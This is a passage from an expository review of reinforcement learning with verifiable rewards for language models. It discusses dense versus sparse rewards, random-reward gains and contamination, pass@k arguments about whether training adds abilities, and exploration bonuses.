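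| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Math problem, unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Math problem, raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Both factors had large effects. For Qwen3-1.7B, a dense reward raised the final success rate from 10.0% to 48.8%, while keeping the sparse reward and raising the starting probability brought it to 98.7%. For Qwen2-1.5B, the higher starting probability produced nearly all of the improvement, and the dense reward helped little. On the math problem, the two changes were about equally effective. These comparisons can't show which factor matters more in general, because the results depend on how much the researchers changed each one.

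The starting probability also affected learning speed. With the sparse reward, the unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly, while the version with a raised starting probability improved from the beginning.

There was no fixed starting success rate above which training worked. A start of about 4% was enough for the quotation but not for the math problem. Clay and colleagues describe the sparse-reward run that started at 0.48% as a failure, but its success rate rose 20-fold, so longer training might have worked.

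No model that started at 0.00% ever produced its target with either reward. The formula above explains this for the sparse reward, but not for the dense reward, whose graded scores still differ within a group. Edit distance may be a poor guide when the model is far from the quotation, because unrelated sentences also share many letters with it. It is also imprecise near the target, since an answer with one wrong letter in the 68-character quotation earns 0.985. Clay and colleagues think this is why the raised Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

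The math problem shows how much a designer may have to know to write a dense reward. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factorises into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A larger language model checked each solution for five steps, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the repeated pair. The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with later steps worth more so that the model would not learn to complete only the easy ones. An answer of 118 earned 0.6 and the correct answer earned 1.

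The suppressed version never gave the correct answer to this problem, but with the dense reward its average score rose to about 0.6. An answer of 118 receives that score, so the model may have relearned everything except the last step.

Clay and colleagues tested each model on the same quotation or problem they had trained it on, so their results show what a model needs to learn one behaviour, but not whether the learning would carry over to other problems. They also changed the target's starting probability by training on the target itself, which is a narrower intervention than giving the model a better representation.

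### Equal accuracy, unequal learning

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that a model's current success rate is a poor guide to how much it will learn. They used released checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints are copies saved at different points in pretraining, so these had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts of text. The researchers trained each one for 500 steps on computer-generated arithmetic problems in the style of a school test.

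Two checkpoints both started at 3.5% accuracy. With the same rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

The amount of pretraining made an even larger difference when it varied over a wider range. A checkpoint trained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 percentage points on average from correct rewards. One trained on 3,896 billion tokens started at only 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. Both received the same rewards for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from what the networks had learned by predicting text, including knowledge that their answers did not yet show.

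How much pretraining a model needs depends on the task. After OLMo-2 had been pretrained on 462 billion tokens, reinforcement learning brought it to 97.5% on questions about invented facts, where guessing scores 25%, but to only 8.5% on the arithmetic problems.

The later checkpoint learned arithmetic very quickly in these 500 steps of reinforcement learning, but it first needed nearly 4 trillion tokens of text. This is why we asked for two figures in the first section, one for the reinforcement learning alone and one for all the training.

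### Why do random rewards sometimes work?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve when trained with rewards that have no connection with its answers. This should not happen if reward sets the pace of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

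| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Other models responded differently. OLMo-2 gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Llama models stayed flat or got worse with random ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a math competition whose problems appeared after the model was trained. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

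GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if rewards are random and most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The correctness of most rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards increased the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without further training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models, which did not use code well.

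With correct rewards, the model also used code more at first, but then used it less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that correct rewards taught it more than the habit of using code.

A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from training with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that any training method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting the model with a few examples, which requires no training. By this standard, the gain from random rewards is better evidence that the standard prompt suited the model badly than that training improved its reasoning.

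Shao and colleagues suggested that random rewards could strengthen a useful habit through clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. In a single update, clipping stops rewarding a token for becoming more than about 20% more likely than before. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This might favour whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, though results varied greatly between runs.

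Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues kept their explanation in a February 2026 revision but added that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. Both groups saw some runs improve without clipping, so clipping can't be necessary for the gains.

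Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, gave models the beginning of each test question and checked whether they could complete the question and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do this for many MATH-500 problems, while Llama and OLMo showed no sign of having memorised them. Training with uninformative rewards made the memorised answers more probable even as the model got worse at predicting the text as a whole. Yan and colleagues found that the model retrieves these answers in layers 18 to 20, and they could raise or lower its score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there.

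This is strong evidence that memorization accounts for part of the gain on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that they treat as free of leaks, accuracy rose only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. But contamination cannot explain all of the gains, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards on problems they had generated themselves.

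Chen and colleagues propose that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already strong on the training problems. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. They measure the damage as the advantage that correct answers lose because the rewards are random, and its average is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Consistent with this, a strong Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the training problems became harder.

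However, the formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so Chen and colleagues need a further argument about which kinds of error dominate. The average damage equals the whole advantage that correct answers would have had with accurate rewards, so random rewards do not favour correct answers on average. The model explains why a strong learner loses less and fluctuates less, but not where the gains come from.

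Clay and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on the range of training problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with random rewards on 100 math prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts it barely improved on one math test and got worse on another. They argue that a narrow set makes the model repeat its most likely behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is good. OLMo 3's answers did become slightly more predictable after training on a narrow set, but its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. Neither their argument nor the idea that strong models benefit easily explains this fall, since a model that starts at 86% ought to gain by repeating its most likely answers. With the broad set, OLMo 3 got worse at everything they tested.

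### The same answers and the same coin tosses

In all of these experiments, each model wrote its own answers, so the models received random rewards for different text. Mao and colleagues removed this difference using two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and the other trained on a further 5 billion tokens of text chosen for quality and relevance to particular tasks. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, which the researchers stored with random rewards. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination.

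| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Final accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

This comes close to the fair test described in the first section, because the experience and rewards are identical and only the learner differs. The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The choice of answers mattered about as much as the choice of learner. With the later checkpoint as the learner, switching from the earlier checkpoint's answers to its own added 9.2 points to the average gain. With the later checkpoint's answers, switching from the earlier learner to the later one added 10.8 points. The best runs are less informative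 because each is the best of 16, so it partly reflects luck.

Another experiment replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, one checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. When the whole prompt was random, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained a real problem, so the model could not have learned from correct answers. Random rewards seem to work by making the model's approach to problems more reliable, and the instruction is enough to bring out that approach.

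Random rewards don't do this reliably. Over 12 checkpoints from this later phase, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

Comparing random with correct rewards gives a rough measure of how much of the improvement depends on accurate rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, so accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the gain. OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining gained 4.3 points with random rewards and 79.5 with correct ones, so accuracy accounted for about 95%. A model that already has a good method but uses it inconsistently can improve with almost any reward, while one that has the necessary knowledge but no reliable method needs rewards that identify its correct answers. The same OLMo-2 model early in pretraining gained almost nothing from either kind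 of reward.

### Does training add abilities or only select among them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR makes a model better at using abilities it already had. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For one problem with a success probability of $p$,

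$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 92% of such problems and the trained model only 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

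A model can guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program must pass every test. The base models could also plausibly have written the trained models' solutions.

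Models that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did solve problems beyond the base model's range. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that learning from worked solutions requires much larger changes to a network. Such solutions can contain methods the model would not have come up with, while RLVR can only reward what the model itself writes.

Even if RLVR only selects among existing abilities, it can be very useful. A model that solves a problem in one attempt instead of 128 doesn't need a program to pick out the correct answer. What counts as an existing ability depends on $k$, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so they use values of $k$ that are practical today.

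Training can also make a model lose abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that this loss occurs on problems that the base model usually fails but can solve with repeated attempts. Training commits the model to one approach, which is often the wrong one for these problems. The paper offers a method meant to prevent the loss, not to discover new solutions.

Clay and colleagues argue, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that the limit comes from sparse rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. Their dense-reward results support this only in part. Before training, the unmodified model had already solved the math problem about five times in 128 attempts, so it would succeed at least once in 64 attempts 92% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, with a 0.48% chance of producing the quotation on each attempt, would do so at least once in 500 attempts 91% of the time. By the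 pass@k standard, both behaviours were within the base models' range. The dense reward made rare behaviour common where a sparse reward had largely failed, which is an important gain in learning speed but not clear evidence of a new ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problems on which the model never produces a correct answer and so gets no signal. It argues that the model needs some outside structure before reward can teach it anything on these problems, and that a curriculum, a suitable ordering of the training tasks, can provide it. To show that an ability is new, it proposes checking that the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts, which is a sensible test. A curriculum might work for the same reason that starting near the exit could help the agent in the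 corridor with 20 doors.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead reward variety. They summarise each answer as a vector $h$, taken from the pretrained network's internal activity, and add a bonus to its reward in proportion to

$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_jh_j^{\top}$$

where the sum covers all the answers in the group. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, all vectors have length 1, and seven of eight answers take the same approach. Each of those seven has a bonus term of 1/8. If the eighth answer's vector is perpendicular to theirs, its term is 1/2. The scores differ even if no answer is correct, so the model keeps exploring where ordinary GRPO would stop.

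With this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct no longer fell behind its starting version at large $k$. On the 2024 AIME problems, it solved as many with 80 attempts as a model trained by ordinary GRPO did with 256. The bonus is a reward, but it works only because the pretrained representation distinguishes new approaches from rewordings of old ones, so here the representation improves learning by improving the reward.

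Current work therefore supports neither side's strongest claim. With pass/fail rewards and an ordinary set of problems, RLVR mostly makes occasional successes reliable, and it can lose some of the rarer ones. Better rewards, exploration and task selection reduce both problems. Yue and colleagues tested open models from 2024 and 2025 with relatively short training, and they expect longer training and interaction with an environment to do better. AlphaProof, which learned from a hundred million proofs of its own, had far more opportunity to build on its early successes. The most direct test so far of the claim that a dense reward can teach a language model something it could not do at all used the unmodified Qwen3-8B. The model did not produce the quotation once in 10,000 attempts, before or after training.
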